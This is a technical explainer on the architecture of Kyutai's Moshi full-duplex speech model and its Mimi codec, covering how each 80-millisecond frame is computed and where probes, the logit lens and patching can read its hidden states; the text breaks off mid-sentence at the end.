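# Moshi's two-transformer design and where its computation can be probed

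## What Moshi is and what probing a model means

Moshi is a spoken dialogue model from Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris. It takes in a person's voice as sound and returns its own voice as sound, and it does both at the same time, which engineers call full duplex. Kyutai introduced it on 3 July 2024, according to Kyutai's *Blog*. The *Moshi open-source release* (2024) followed on 18 September, with the weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), code for running them and a technical report. Anyone can therefore run the model on their own hardware and record what happens inside it, which outsiders can't do with the voice modes of commercial assistants.

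*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), the technical report, contrasts the model's design with the usual voice assistant, which is a chain of separate programs for detecting speech, transcribing it, writing a reply with a text model and synthesising that reply as speech. The delays add up to several seconds. Transcription loses the tone of voice, and the chain requires speakers to take turns without overlapping, although overlapping speech takes up 10 to 20% of spoken time in human conversation. Moshi doesn't divide conversation into turns. It produces 80 milliseconds of sound for every 80 milliseconds it receives, and that sound is near-silence when it isn't speaking. Its latency is 160 milliseconds in theory, the length of two of these 80-millisecond frames, and about 200 in practice. People take about 230 milliseconds to answer each other, on average across ten languages.

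Moshi's two main parts are Helium, a text model that supplies its large central network, and Mimi, a codec that turns sound into symbols and back. A second, much smaller network, the Depth Transformer, sits between Helium and Mimi's symbols.

### From sound to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed list. Helium's list has 32,000 entries, mostly English words and pieces of words. The network is an autoregressive transformer, which takes all the tokens so far and outputs the probability that each entry in the list comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. The network turns each token into a vector, a row of numbers, and each layer updates that vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Helium has 32 layers,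 and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Methods for looking inside a model start from these hidden states.

Speech has no ready-made list of tokens, so a neural codec has to make one. An encoder network compresses the waveform into a short series of vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with entry numbers from learned lists called codebooks, and a decoder network rebuilds the waveform from those numbers. Mimi, Moshi's codec, produces one vector per frame, at 12.5 frames a second, and represents each vector with eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks with 2,048 entries.

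The quantizer uses residual vector quantization. As a small example, suppose the encoder outputs the vector (3.4, 1.2), and the first codebook holds four entries, (0, 0), (3, 1), (1, 4) and (−2, 2). The second entry is the nearest, so the first token is 2. Subtracting that entry leaves a remainder, called the residual, of (0.4, 0.2). A second codebook holds finer corrections, (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.3). The fourth is the nearest to the residual, so the second token is 4. The decoder looks up both entries and adds them, which gives (3.3, 1.3). The second stage reduces the error from about 0.45 to about 0.14.

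Eight stored entries in this example can describe sixteen different points. In general, D stages with K entries each can divide the space into as many as K to the power D regions (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Autoregressive Image Generation using Residual Quantization*). Mimi's eight codebooks carry 11 bits each, or 88 bits a frame and 1,100 bits a second. A single codebook carrying 88 bits would need 2 to the power 88 entries. Mimi's first codebook is parallel to the chain of the other seven, instead of at its head as in the textbook scheme, because Kyutai trained that codebook to track speech sounds.

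### A large transformer over time, a small one within the frame

At eight tokens a frame, audio takes 100 tokens a second, or 30,000 for five minutes of talk. English text takes only three or four tokens per second of speech. A 7-billion-parameter network could not keep up with a live conversation if it had to run once per audio token.

Moshi's two-transformer design comes from image generation. Lee and colleagues coded a 256 by 256 pixel image as an 8 by 8 grid with a stack of codes in each cell, and predicted the codes with a pair of networks called the RQ-Transformer. A "spatial transformer" ran once per cell and condensed all earlier cells into one context vector. A "depth transformer" started from that vector and predicted the cell's codes one after another. *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar division to raw bytes, with a large global model running between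 patches of bytes and a small local model inside each patch. *UniAudio* (2023) applied the multi-scale design to codec tokens for speech, music and other sound. *Generative Pre-trained Speech Language Model with Efficient Hierarchical Transformer* (2024) used a similar hierarchy to model semantic and acoustic tokens in one stage, where earlier systems had needed several. For Moshi, Défossez and colleagues ran the large network over time steps instead of image cells and called it the Temporal Transformer. They gave the Depth Transformer separate weights for each codebook, introduced a short delay between semantic and acoustic tokens, and generated both kinds together so that the model can speak while it computes.

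The reasons Yu and colleagues gave for the division carry over to speech. A small local network is enough because most bytes in a patch are easy to predict once the first few are known, as when only the end of a word is missing. Some local network is still necessary, because if the next three letters are "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, a model that draws each letter independently will also produce "cag" and "dot". Yu and colleagues also noticed that the prediction error rose towards the end of each patch, where the result depends more on the weaker local model.

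Moshi's small network has 6 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the large one. This design saves considerable computation because the large network runs only 12.5 times per second of audio. Kyutai reported that Moshi can speak in real time on a single L4 graphics card or an M3 MacBook Pro.

### How Kyutai trained it

The Temporal Transformer began as a copy of Helium, which had already been trained on text, and the Depth Transformer began with random weights. Défossez and colleagues then trained the two together on audio in four stages.

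| Stage | Data | Steps | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium text training | 2.1 trillion tokens of public English text | 500,000 | The language model that becomes the Temporal Transformer |
| Single-stream audio | 7 million hours, mostly English speech, all speakers in one stream | 1,000,000 | Audio tokens and the text aligned with them |
| Simulated two-stream audio | The same recordings, with software separating one speaker from the rest | 100,000 | One stream for Moshi, one for the other party |
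| Fisher telephone calls | 2,000 hours, each caller on a separate channel | 10,000 | Overlap and natural turn-taking |
| Synthetic instruction dialogues | More than 20,000 hours, scripted by Helium and voiced by Kyutai's speech synthesis | 30,000 | The role of a helpful assistant with one steady voice |

The telephone calls were necessary because the simulated streams contain no overlapping speech and their inactive speaker is perfectly silent, which never happens on a real line. During the single-stream stage, the text was randomly shifted up to 0.6 seconds ahead of or behind the audio; later stages used no shift. From the third row of the table onwards, the text stream contained only the words of the main speaker, whose place Moshi takes.

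Text-only batches made up half of the single-stream stage and a tenth of the next stage, to preserve what Helium had learned. These batches can only have trained the Temporal Transformer, not the Depth Transformer, because the text token comes directly from the Temporal Transformer's output. This suggests that grammar and facts are stored mainly in the larger Temporal Transformer, but confirming it would require measurement. The training loss gave the text token as much weight as all of a frame's audio tokens combined, and gave a semantic audio token 100 times the weight of an acoustic one.

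### Moshi in late 2026

Moshi is small and now old, but Kyutai has not replaced it. The PyTorch checkpoints in Kyutai's *Moshi v0.1 Release*, Moshiko and Moshika, date from September 2024. Kyutai listed no second version on its blog up to July 2026, and none appears among the later entries in its *Papers*. When Kyutai's researchers worked on spoken mathematics in 2026, they trained GLM-4-Voice, a model from outside Kyutai.

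The architecture has spread, however. NAVER LABS Europe's *full duplex multimodal speech native models* (2026), a seminar abstract from September, counts as one "Moshi framework" Kyutai's translation models Hibiki and Hibiki-Zero, its speech recognition and synthesis, and MoshiVis, which converses about images. The closest relatives of the original are these:

- PersonaPlex accepts a voice prompt and a text prompt that set the speaker and the role, as *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) describes it.
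- J-Moshi and LLM-jp-Moshi speak Japanese, after fine-tuning on different dialogue datasets.
- Human-1 speaks Hindi, and comes from Singh, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-1*.
- MoshiRAG, which Kyutai released in April 2026, fetches facts from an outside source while the conversation goes on.
- Moshi-RL and PersonaPlex-RL are the two English models after reinforcement learning on conversational timing.
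- Moshi-MTB, from *MultiTalk* (2026), handles long bilingual conversations among several people.

The original Moshi has fallen behind as a conversation partner. Singh and colleagues quote a turn-taking success rate of 71% for it on the Indian-English portion of a benchmark, while the four commercial assistants in their Hindi table score between 85% and 99%. The comparison is only rough because the languages differ.

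To adapt Moshi to Hindi, Singh and colleagues gave it a new tokenizer, restarted the text embeddings and the text head from random values, and kept the audio embeddings and both transformers' blocks, with Mimi frozen. The text loss then fell almost as fast as the audio losses, which they take as a sign that the transformer weights carry over from one script to another. This is suggestive, but they report no comparison run with fresh transformer weights, so it is hard to know how much of the speed came from the old weights and how much from 26,000 hours of Hindi.

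### Probe, logit lens and patching

Studying what a network contains requires methods that work on its hidden states. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) adapted three such methods, all standard for text models, to speech recognition and tested them on OpenAI's recogniser Whisper and the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio.

A probe is a small classifier. The researcher runs the frozen network on labelled examples, stores the hidden states h of one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label from them. A linear probe computes Wh + b, and training changes only W and b. High accuracy on new examples means that a linear map can extract the property from that layer. Glazer and colleagues recovered the speaker's gender from layer 25 of Whisper's encoder with 94.6% accuracy. Qwen2-Audio uses the same encoder, but its written answers about the speaker's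 gender were correct only 87.8% of the time.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The same paper gives an example from Whisper, which sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings in which nobody speaks. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 clips of speech and 400 of other sound, concentrating on sounds that Whisper turns into coherent words, and trained probes on the decoder's hidden states. From layer 10 to layer 28, the probes separated the two kinds without error, yet the decoder still produced sentences for sounds that weren't speech. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since the layer may hold it in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract. Larger classifiers can detect more, but they may also compute the property themselves from other information in the hidden state, which is a good reason to keep probes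 small.

The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends in a matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The lens applies this matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a guess at the output from each layer. Glazer and colleagues use it to find the layer at which the top guess first matches the final token. Moshi's text head is such a matrix, applied directly to the output of the Temporal Transformer, so the lens can produce guesses about the next text token from every layer of that transformer. It cannot do the same for the audio tokens, whose scores come from the Depth Transformer. As with a probe, a word that the lens finds at layer 20 may not affect what follows.

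To show that a model uses the information in a component, a researcher has to change that component's activation and see whether the output changes. In patching, the researcher runs the network on a target input and a reference input, then replaces the component's activation in the target run with its activation from the reference run. Glazer and colleagues write the replacement as (1 − α) times the original activation plus α times the reference activation, so α = 1 is a complete swap. Ablation sets the activation to zero instead. If the output changes, the component helps cause it.

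How much such a change reveals depends on the reference. Glazer and colleagues used white noise, which disrupts the computation. This identifies components that the output depends on but doesn't show what they contribute. A matched pair of inputs can reveal more. Suppose a caller asks Moshi about Paris in one recording and about Rome in another. If copying a single hidden state from the Rome run into the Paris run makes Moshi answer with facts about Rome, that state carries information about the city, and later computation uses it. A null result is weaker evidence, because another component may hold the same information and compensate.

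In an ordinary language model, all of this happens inside one transformer. In Moshi, the backbone finishes processing a frame before the Depth Transformer produces any of that frame's audio tokens, so a probe on the backbone reads a state computed before those tokens exist. Two questions remain: which component carries the linguistic content of the speech Moshi receives and produces, and whether the Depth Transformer can perform computation that probes on the backbone would not detect.

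## How one 80-millisecond frame is computed

The answers to both questions depend on the order in which Moshi computes a frame's tokens and on which values carry over to the next frame. Défossez and colleagues give the computation in six equations, and Kyutai's code shows how the released model carries it out. The relevant functions appear in *Adding LoRA support (#249)*, a change to that code that introduced LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added weights.

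### The seventeen tokens of one step

Moshi represents a conversation as a grid of tokens with 17 rows and adds one column every 80 milliseconds. V(s, k) is the token in row k of column s, and V(s) is the whole column. Column 0 holds a fixed starting value in every row. W(s) is the text token of step s. A(t, q) is the token from codebook q for frame t of Moshi's own voice, and A′(t, q) is the corresponding token for the user's voice.

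The table below shows column 50 of a conversation in which Moshi is saying its own name. Frames are numbered from 1, so frame 50 runs from 3.92 to 4.00 seconds. The token numbers are made up.

| Row | Symbol | Content | Example | Audio frame | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W(50) | Text | "M", the first piece of "Moshi" | – | Text head |
| 2 | A(50, 1) | Moshi, semantic | 1207 | 50 | Depth Transformer |
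| 3 | A(49, 2) | Moshi, acoustic | 88 | 49 | Depth Transformer |
| 4 | A(49, 3) | Moshi, acoustic | 1930 | 49 | Depth Transformer |
| 5 | A(49, 4) | Moshi, acoustic | 411 | 49 | Depth Transformer |
| 6 | A(49, 5) | Moshi, acoustic | 1022 | 49 | Depth Transformer |
| 7 | A(49, 6) | Moshi, acoustic | 7 | 49 | Depth Transformer |
| 8 | A(49, 7) | Moshi, acoustic | 1655 | 49 | Depth Transformer |
| 9 | A(49, 8) | Moshi, acoustic | 342 | 49 | Depth Transformer |
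| 10 | A′(50, 1) | User, semantic | 615 | 50 | Microphone, through Mimi |
| 11 | A′(49, 2) | User, acoustic | 1804 | 49 | Microphone, through Mimi |
| 12 | A′(49, 3) | User, acoustic | 233 | 49 | Microphone, through Mimi |
| 13 | A′(49, 4) | User, acoustic | 976 | 49 | Microphone, through Mimi |
| 14 | A′(49, 5) | User, acoustic | 1511 | 49 | Microphone, through Mimi |
| 15 | A′(49, 6) | User, acoustic | 60 | 49 | Microphone, through Mimi |
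| 16 | A′(49, 7) | User, acoustic | 1289 | 49 | Microphone, through Mimi |
| 17 | A′(49, 8) | User, acoustic | 744 | 49 | Microphone, through Mimi |

Equation 6 of the technical report defines this layout. The acoustic tokens, in rows 3–9 and 11–17, belong to frame 49, one frame earlier than the semantic tokens in the same column. Equation 4 defines this shift for an acoustic delay of τ steps. The acoustic tokens in column s are those of frame s − τ, and the first τ columns hold zeros in those rows because no earlier frame exists. Kyutai trained with τ = 2 in the single-stream stage and τ = 1 afterwards. Equation 5 defines row 1, which holds EPAD just before a word, then the word's tokens, and PAD everywhere else.

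Kyutai noted at the release that the delay comes from MusicGen, a model that generates music. The delay shifts work from the small Depth Transformer to the large backbone. The semantic token of frame 49 is already in column 49, so all 32 layers of the backbone have processed it before the acoustic tokens of frame 49 are generated in step 50. Without the delay, the Depth Transformer alone would have to fit the acoustic tokens to the semantic one. Défossez and colleagues found that a delay of one or two steps greatly improved the generated speech. As a side effect, Moshi chooses the text and semantic tokens of step 50 before the acoustic tokens of frame 49, so the acoustic detail can depend on the speech sound that comes next.

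The rows of column 50 become available at different times. Ignoring computing time, rows 1 to 9 are available at 3.92 seconds. So are rows 11 to 17, which hold the acoustic tokens from the user's frame 49, because Mimi has already encoded that frame and the software delays its acoustic tokens by one column. Row 10 becomes available when the user's frame 50 ends, at 4.00 seconds. The complete column is then the input for step 51.

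### From seventeen tokens to one context vector

To compute step s, the software looks up each token of the previous column in a learned embedding table and adds the 17 results:

x_s = E₁(V(s−1, 1)) + E₂(V(s−1, 2)) + … + E₁₇(V(s−1, 17))

Each row has its own table E, which stores a vector of 4,096 numbers for every possible token. The sum x_s also has 4,096 numbers. Kyutai's code computes this sum by looping over the audio rows and then adding the text row. It can also add a conditioning vector, which the paper's equations don't include.

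After this addition, the text and both voices share one residual stream, the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds its result to. No block of its 4,096 numbers is reserved for the user, so the location of information in a hidden state doesn't show which stream it came from. The tokens can still be identifiable from the sum, since 4,096 dimensions leave room for the 17 tables to use different directions, but only training determines whether they do. The earlier full-duplex model dGSLM used a Siamese design, with twin networks for the two speakers, so a researcher could record one speaker's side separately. In Moshi, a researcher has to change one stream's tokens and rerun the model to find where the information came from.

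The vector x_s then passes through the backbone's 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block with 32 heads, which mixes in information from earlier steps, and a feed-forward block with an inner width of 11,264, which transforms the vector of the current step on its own. Attention covers 3,000 steps, or four minutes. Older material can still have an indirect effect, because the stored states of a step four minutes back already contain information from the steps before it. A final normalisation rescales the output of layer 32, and the result is the context vector. Equation 1 summarises the whole path:

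z_s = Temporal(V(0), V(1), …, V(s−1))

The code applies the normalisation before both the text head and the Depth Transformer, so z_s differs slightly from the raw output of layer 32. Anyone who uses the logit lens on an earlier layer should apply the same normalisation before the text head.

### One text token, then eight audio tokens

The text head turns z_s into 32,000 logits, the softmax function converts these to probabilities, and the software samples the text token W(s) from them. In the example, this step puts "M" in row 1 of column 50.

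The Depth Transformer then works down the column. Equation 2 gives its logits for row k, and equation 3 gives what they approximate after training:

l(s, k) = Depth(z_s, V(s, 1), …, V(s, k−1))

softmax(l(s, k)) ≈ P(V(s, k), given all earlier columns and rows 1 to k−1 of this one)

So each token depends on all the tokens above it in its column.

The vector z_s is four times as wide as the Depth Transformer's hidden states, so the code has to shrink it. For codebook q, whose token goes into row q + 1, the input is

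u_q = P_q · z_s + D_q(V(s, q))

where P_q is a learned matrix and D_q an embedding table. V(s, q) is the token just chosen, one row further up. For the first codebook it is the text token, so in the example u₁ combines z₅₀ with the embedding of "M". Six layers with 16 attention heads process u₁, a last linear layer produces 2,048 logits, and the software draws 1207. Then u₂ combines z₅₀ with the embedding of 1207, the six layers run again with attention to both positions, and the draw gives 88. After eight rounds, rows 2 to 9 are full. The token from the eighth codebook never enters the Depth Transformer, because nothing in the frame comes after it.

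These tables are separate from the backbone's. When Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues replaced Moshi's English vocabulary to build J-Moshi (*Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*, 2025), they had to reinitialize the text head and two text embedding tables, one in each transformer.

The context vector z_s therefore enters the Depth Transformer eight times, through a different matrix for each codebook. Each matrix maps 4,096 dimensions to 1,024, so at least 3,072 independent directions of z_s have no direct effect on that codebook's input. Together the eight matrices have 8,192 output dimensions, enough to cover all of z_s. Patching one direction of z_s could change the semantic token without changing the input for codebook 5, at least until the changed token affects that input.

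The Depth Transformer's layers also differ between codebooks, because each codebook has its own linear, projection and feed-forward weights. "Layer 3" is therefore eight layers with different weights, and a probe trained on the activations for codebook 2 may well fail on those for codebook 5. Kyutai's code has a setting that lets several codebooks share weights, so it is worth checking a related model's configuration before pooling activations across codebooks.

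Hugging Face's Transformers library has its own version of Moshi, and its documentation confirms the layer counts and main widths but gives different feed-forward widths from the technical report. For the backbone, it gives 22,528, twice the report's 11,264, presumably because the block is gated, meaning that one half of the numbers scales the other half. Halving does not explain the difference for the Depth Transformer, where the documentation gives 5,632, half of which is 2,816, and the report gives 4,096. For recording activations inside these blocks, the shapes of the downloaded weights are a more reliable guide.

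### Where the 160 milliseconds come from

Suppose the user starts a word at the beginning of frame 50, at 3.92 seconds. Mimi can't encode the frame until it ends, at 4.00 seconds. Column 50, which now contains the user's new semantic token, then goes into the backbone, and step 51 produces Moshi's semantic token for frame 51 and its acoustic tokens for frame 50. Frame 51 is the first whose semantic token can depend on the user's word, but Mimi can't turn that frame into sound without its acoustic tokens. Step 52 produces them at 4.08 seconds, after the next frame of user audio. Playback of frame 51 can start then, 160 milliseconds after the user's word began. With an acoustic delay of τ steps, the theoretical latency is 80 × (1 + τ) milliseconds, so the two-step delay used in the first audio stage would have made it 240 milliseconds. The measured latency is about 200 milliseconds, which leaves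 about 40 for computation and audio handling.

Some of the user's audio can affect Moshi's output earlier or later than this schedule. The acoustic tokens of Moshi's frame 50, which step 51 produces at 4.00 seconds, can already depend on the user's semantic token, although the semantic token of Moshi's frame 50 is fixed by then. The user's acoustic tokens for frame 50 don't reach the backbone until column 51. Information carried only by those tokens can't affect Moshi's semantic tokens before frame 52, which becomes playable 240 milliseconds after the user's word began. An experiment that changes the user's audio and measures how soon Moshi's output changes should find different delays for the two kinds of token.

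The code follows the same schedule. The first call to the generation function returns nothing because no frame is complete yet. The training function shifts the audio logits back into line with the original audio frames, so step 50 produces the semantic logits at index 50 and the acoustic logits at index 49. It does not shift hidden states recorded inside the network, so a researcher who pairs logits and hidden states by index will be one step off for seven of the eight codebooks.

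### Which links exist between frames

Every layer of the backbone carries information forward in time. Each layer computes keys and values from its input and stores them for its own use at later steps. No further layer takes the output of layer 32 as input, so what layer 32 adds at step s goes into z_s and can influence later steps only through the tokens Moshi then generates.

The links out of the Depth Transformer are much narrower:

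- Its hidden states do not reach the next frame. During training, the code rearranges a batch of B conversations with T frames each into B × T separate sequences of eight positions. Attention can't cross from one sequence to another, so two conversations of 100 frames become 200 unconnected sequences. Hugging Face's version likewise limits the context to the number of codebooks.
- Only its chosen tokens go back to the backbone. After each step, the generation loop writes the text token and the audio tokens into a cache, and the next step takes its input from there. The probabilities are gone by then, so a token that Moshi drew with 99% probability looks the same to the backbone as one it drew with 2%. The eight audio tokens carry 88 bits at most.
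- It receives nothing directly from the user. Its embedding tables cover the text token and Moshi's own audio tokens, so whatever it uses about the user's speech comes through z_s or the text token.
- Its audio tokens can't influence the text token of the same step, which Moshi has already chosen. They can influence the next one.

The Rust version of the model has an equally narrow interface. According to Docs.rs' *Struct LmModel*, the function that samples from the Depth Transformer takes a tensor, the text token and a list of forced audio tokens, and returns a list of token numbers. Researchers can use the forced tokens to fix the semantic token and let the model choose the rest. The architecture restricts the Depth Transformer's output to tokens whatever the weights are, but this doesn't establish how much computation it could do that isn't visible in those tokens.

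### Eight audio tokens or sixteen

Published descriptions disagree about how many audio tokens the Depth Transformer predicts. Under equations 2 and 6, it predicts rows 2 to 17, which is sixteen tokens, half of them the user's. Ohashi and colleagues also describe it as sampling eight tokens for Moshi and eight for the user. *RetroThinker* (2026) and Hugging Face's documentation give the number as eight.

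The released Moshi predicts eight audio codebooks per frame. In Kyutai's code, the `dep_q` setting determines how many codebooks the Depth Transformer generates, independently of how many the backbone takes in. The generation loop writes the generated codebooks to the rows below the text token and fills the remaining rows from the microphone. Kyutai's instructions for the PyTorch version describe the result of each step as one text token plus eight audio tokens, so `dep_q` is 8. (A comment in those instructions puts the text token at index 1, but the code writes it to index 0.) A third-party Rust version, Docs.rs' *rlx-moshi 0.2.9*, also lists eight generated codebooks and eight from the user. Counting the output layers in the downloaded weights is a quick way to check this number.

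The model was trained to predict sixteen audio tokens per frame, half of them for the user's side. Défossez and colleagues needed the user's half so that the model could generate both sides of a simulated dialogue for offline evaluation, and they note that a live conversation ignores those predictions and uses the user's real audio. Leaving the user's half out of the release therefore does not affect live conversations.

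The released Moshi has no output layer for the user's codebooks, so researchers cannot read a prediction of the user's speech directly from its output. The backbone may still compute one. The training loss in the paper covers all 17 rows, including the user's, and z_s was the main source of information for predicting the user's next tokens. Training therefore favored encoding information about the user's upcoming speech in z_s. It is an open question whether that information remains after fine-tuning. Training a probe to predict A′(s, 1) from z_s, before that frame of user audio arrives, would test this directly.

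Related models may offer a shortcut, because some seem to predict the user's audio as well as their own. Ohashi and colleagues gave J-Moshi ten seconds of a recorded dialogue, let it continue for twenty, and measured the gaps and overlaps between the two speakers. That requires generating both sides, so J-Moshi appears to have all sixteen outputs. However, they started from the released Moshiko weights and list only text-related parts as newly initialised, so it isn't clear where the weights for the user's eight codebooks came from. PersonaPlex also seems to have sixteen outputs. In *KMoshi (init)*, spidyun, who is an outsider to PersonaPlex, gives `dep_q` as 16 for the depth decoder that this Korean model borrows from it. Kyutai's generation loop would need a change before such a model could hold a live conversation, because a `dep_q` of 16 leaves no rows for the microphone.

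The technical report's paragraph on inference has an off-by-one error. It assigns rows 2 to 2 + Q to Moshi's audio, where Q = 8 is the number of codebooks, which gives nine rows (2 to 10) for eight codebooks. By equation 6, Moshi's audio ends at row 9, and row 10 is the user's semantic token. Code that followed the paragraph literally would replace that token, the most informative part of the user's speech, with the model's own prediction.

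The generation function in Hugging Face's version of Moshi receives no new user audio while it runs and treats the user as silent, so it is suitable for studying a reply to a finished recording but not interruptions. Hugging Face's documentation recommends Kyutai's original code for streaming.

### Where a value can be read

At each step s, a researcher can record the values in the table below. Layers are numbered from 1, and step s takes column s − 1 as its input. The most recent user tokens that can affect the network values in the table are therefore the semantic token of frame s − 1 and the acoustic tokens of frame s − 2.

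| Value | Shape | How often | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's audio tokens | 8 tokens, each one of 2,048 | 12.5 times a second | The user's sound up to the end of the frame, including earlier sound that Mimi's encoder retains |
| Summed input x_s | 4,096 numbers | 12.5 times a second | The 17 tokens of column s − 1 only |
| Backbone hidden states | 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers | 12.5 times a second | Columns up to s − 1 |
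| Backbone attention weights | 32 layers × 32 heads, each covering up to 3,000 steps | 12.5 times a second | Columns up to s − 1 |
| Context vector z_s | 4,096 numbers | 12.5 times a second | Columns up to s − 1, after all layers and the final normalisation |
| Text logits | 32,000 numbers | 12.5 times a second | z_s only |
| Text token W(s) | One of 32,000 | 12.5 times a second | The text logits and a random draw |
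| Depth Transformer input u_q | 1,024 numbers | 100 times a second | z_s and the token in the row above |
| Depth Transformer hidden states | 1,024 numbers for each of 6 layers | 100 times a second | z_s, W(s) and the audio tokens already chosen in this step |
| Depth Transformer attention weights | 6 layers × 16 heads, each covering up to 8 positions | 100 times a second | z_s, W(s) and the audio tokens already chosen in this step |
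| Audio logits | 2,048 numbers | 100 times a second | z_s, W(s) and the audio tokens already chosen in this step |
| Moshi's audio token | One of 2,048 | 100 times a second | The audio logits and a random draw |
| Decoded sound of frame s − 1 | 1,920 samples at 24 kHz | 12.5 times a second | Moshi's audio tokens for that frame and for earlier frames that Mimi's decoder retains |

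## What the audio codebooks carry

The user's audio tokens are the easiest of these values to study, because Mimi produces them from any recording without running Moshi's transformers. They also provide a baseline for later probes, because they are the backbone's only source of information about the user's speech. If a simple classifier can read a property from the tokens, finding that property in layer 20 reveals little about what the backbone computes.

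### How Mimi learns its semantic token

Mimi's encoder is a stack of convolutions that reduces 24,000 sound samples a second to 12.5 vectors of 512 numbers. One eight-layer transformer sits before the quantizer and another after it. Both use only past sound, so Mimi can run live. Their attention covers 250 positions, which Défossez and colleagues equate with 20 seconds in one passage and 10 in another. The encoder has 25 positions a second at that point, which fits the 10-second figure. A token therefore depends on earlier sound as well as its own 80 milliseconds, so the same sound can get different tokens depending on what came before it.

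Training a codec only to rebuild sound does little to make it give two pronunciations of a vowel the same token. Earlier systems took semantic tokens from a separate self-supervised model, a network that learns from speech without transcripts. Such networks typically need audio from after the moment they are encoding, so they can't run live, and a second encoder adds computation. Kyutai instead used distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's output. The teacher is WavLM, a self-supervised model that outputs 50 vectors a second.

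During training, WavLM's output passes through an average over eight vectors at a time, moving four at a time, which yields 12.5 vectors a second to match Mimi's. A linear projection makes the dimensions agree. If a is the output of Mimi's first quantizer and b the matching WavLM vector, training reduces the cosine distance

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

alongside the losses for sound quality. Mimi doesn't need WavLM after training.

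The target for Mimi's semantic token is an average of eight WavLM vectors, which cover about 160 milliseconds, twice the length of a frame. Kyutai found it critical to let this average include later sound. Mimi's encoder receives only the sound so far, so it can match the target only by predicting what comes next. The semantic token may therefore contain some information about the next speech sound, and a probe that finds the next sound in the backbone could be detecting Mimi's prediction rather than Moshi's.

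### Why the semantic quantizer stands apart

When Kyutai distilled WavLM into codebook 1 of an ordinary residual chain, the codebook's phonetic quality rose but the audio quality fell. Défossez and colleagues suspect that the chain was the cause, because its first codebook has to capture speech sounds and preserve audio quality at once.

Mimi removes this constraint with a split quantizer, which places codebook 1 beside the chain. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) explains that if z is the encoder's vector and e₁ is the entry chosen from codebook 1, an ordinary chain passes the remainder z − e₁ to codebook 2, while Mimi passes all of z. Codebooks 1 and 2 therefore each describe the full frame. This design doesn't keep speech sounds out of the acoustic codebooks, which have to rebuild audible words.

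Kyutai measured phonetic information with the ABX test. The test uses, for example, two recordings of "beg" (A and X) and one of "bag" (B), all from the same speaker. The codec makes an error when X lies closer to B than to A, so random guessing gives a 50% error rate. Kyutai ran the test on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and computed the distances using only the semantic quantizer's output. To measure sound quality, 20 listeners rated how similar reconstructions were to the original audio on a scale from 0 to 100.

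| Version of Mimi | ABX error | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 23.3% | 65.9 |
| Distillation, single chain | 6.5% | 57.8 |
| Distillation, split quantizer | 8.1% | 64.0 |

The split recovers most of the lost sound quality with a small loss in phonetic discrimination. Another version, which learned only from a second network that judges whether audio is real, was rated 81.0 and had an ABX error of 8.7%. Kyutai's claim that its codec sounds better than SemantiCodec holds only for this version, so 8.7% is probably the closest figure to the released codec's error. The split version from the table scored 58.8 in the same listening test, so ratings from separate tests aren't comparable. SpeechTokenizer, an earlier codec that also distils a self-supervised model, has an error of 3.3%, but it uses 50 frames a second.

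### "Semantic" means phonetic

A low ABX error shows that speech sounds are easy to tell apart, but not that the token encodes what a word means. A codec could separate "beg" from "bag" perfectly and still place "beg" no nearer to "plead" than to "lamp".

Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, tested this directly on Mimi and three other codecs. They cut single words out of LibriSpeech and compared the distances between the vectors for synonyms, such as "big" and "large", and near-homophones, such as "accept" and "except", with the distances between those for random words. The method comes from *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (2024), which applied it to WavLM's model family. In all four codecs, the vectors reflected similar sound much more than similar meaning. Shi and colleagues also compared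 how Mimi's word vectors and text embeddings were arranged, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Mimi scored 0.329, only 0.087 more than when they paired the speech and text at random.

A network can still learn a good deal about vocabulary and topic from the audio tokens, but it has to infer both from sequences of them. Kyutai trained a version of Moshi from random weights on audio alone. It gave real words a higher probability than invented ones in 74.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. It gave fitting story endings a higher probability than endings on an unrelated topic 80.9% of the time, but ranked them above subtly incoherent endings only 56.9% of the time.

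### The weight of 100

Défossez and colleagues weighted the semantic token's loss a hundredfold because the losses of the different codebooks competed in early experiments. To test the change, they had the model continue three-second recordings, transcribed the results with Whisper and scored the transcripts with a small text model. The average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more plausible text, fell from 4.09 to 3.75, and the transcripts grew slightly, from 519 to 538 characters. Giving each codebook its own weights in the Depth Transformer lowered the negative log-likelihood further, to 3.65.

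With this setting, the semantic token carries about 93% (100/107) of the weight in one speaker's audio loss. Training therefore pushed the context vector much harder towards predicting speech sounds than acoustic detail. This is a reason to expect probes on the backbone to predict upcoming speech sounds better than acoustic detail.

### Speech sounds in the acoustic codebooks

Several groups have looked for linguistic content outside the semantic token. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) compared codec tokens with those of HuBERT, a self-supervised model whose 100 tokens they used as a proxy for linguistic content. For each codec token, they counted which HuBERT tokens occurred at the same moment. Mimi's acoustic codebooks were still considerably associated with the HuBERT tokens, even though Mimi separates these codebooks from the semantic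 token. Sadok and colleagues suggest that Mimi's long frames may be responsible, since each covers several HuBERT tokens.

Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, measured how much of the uncertainty about a phone, a single speech sound, disappears once the token is known:

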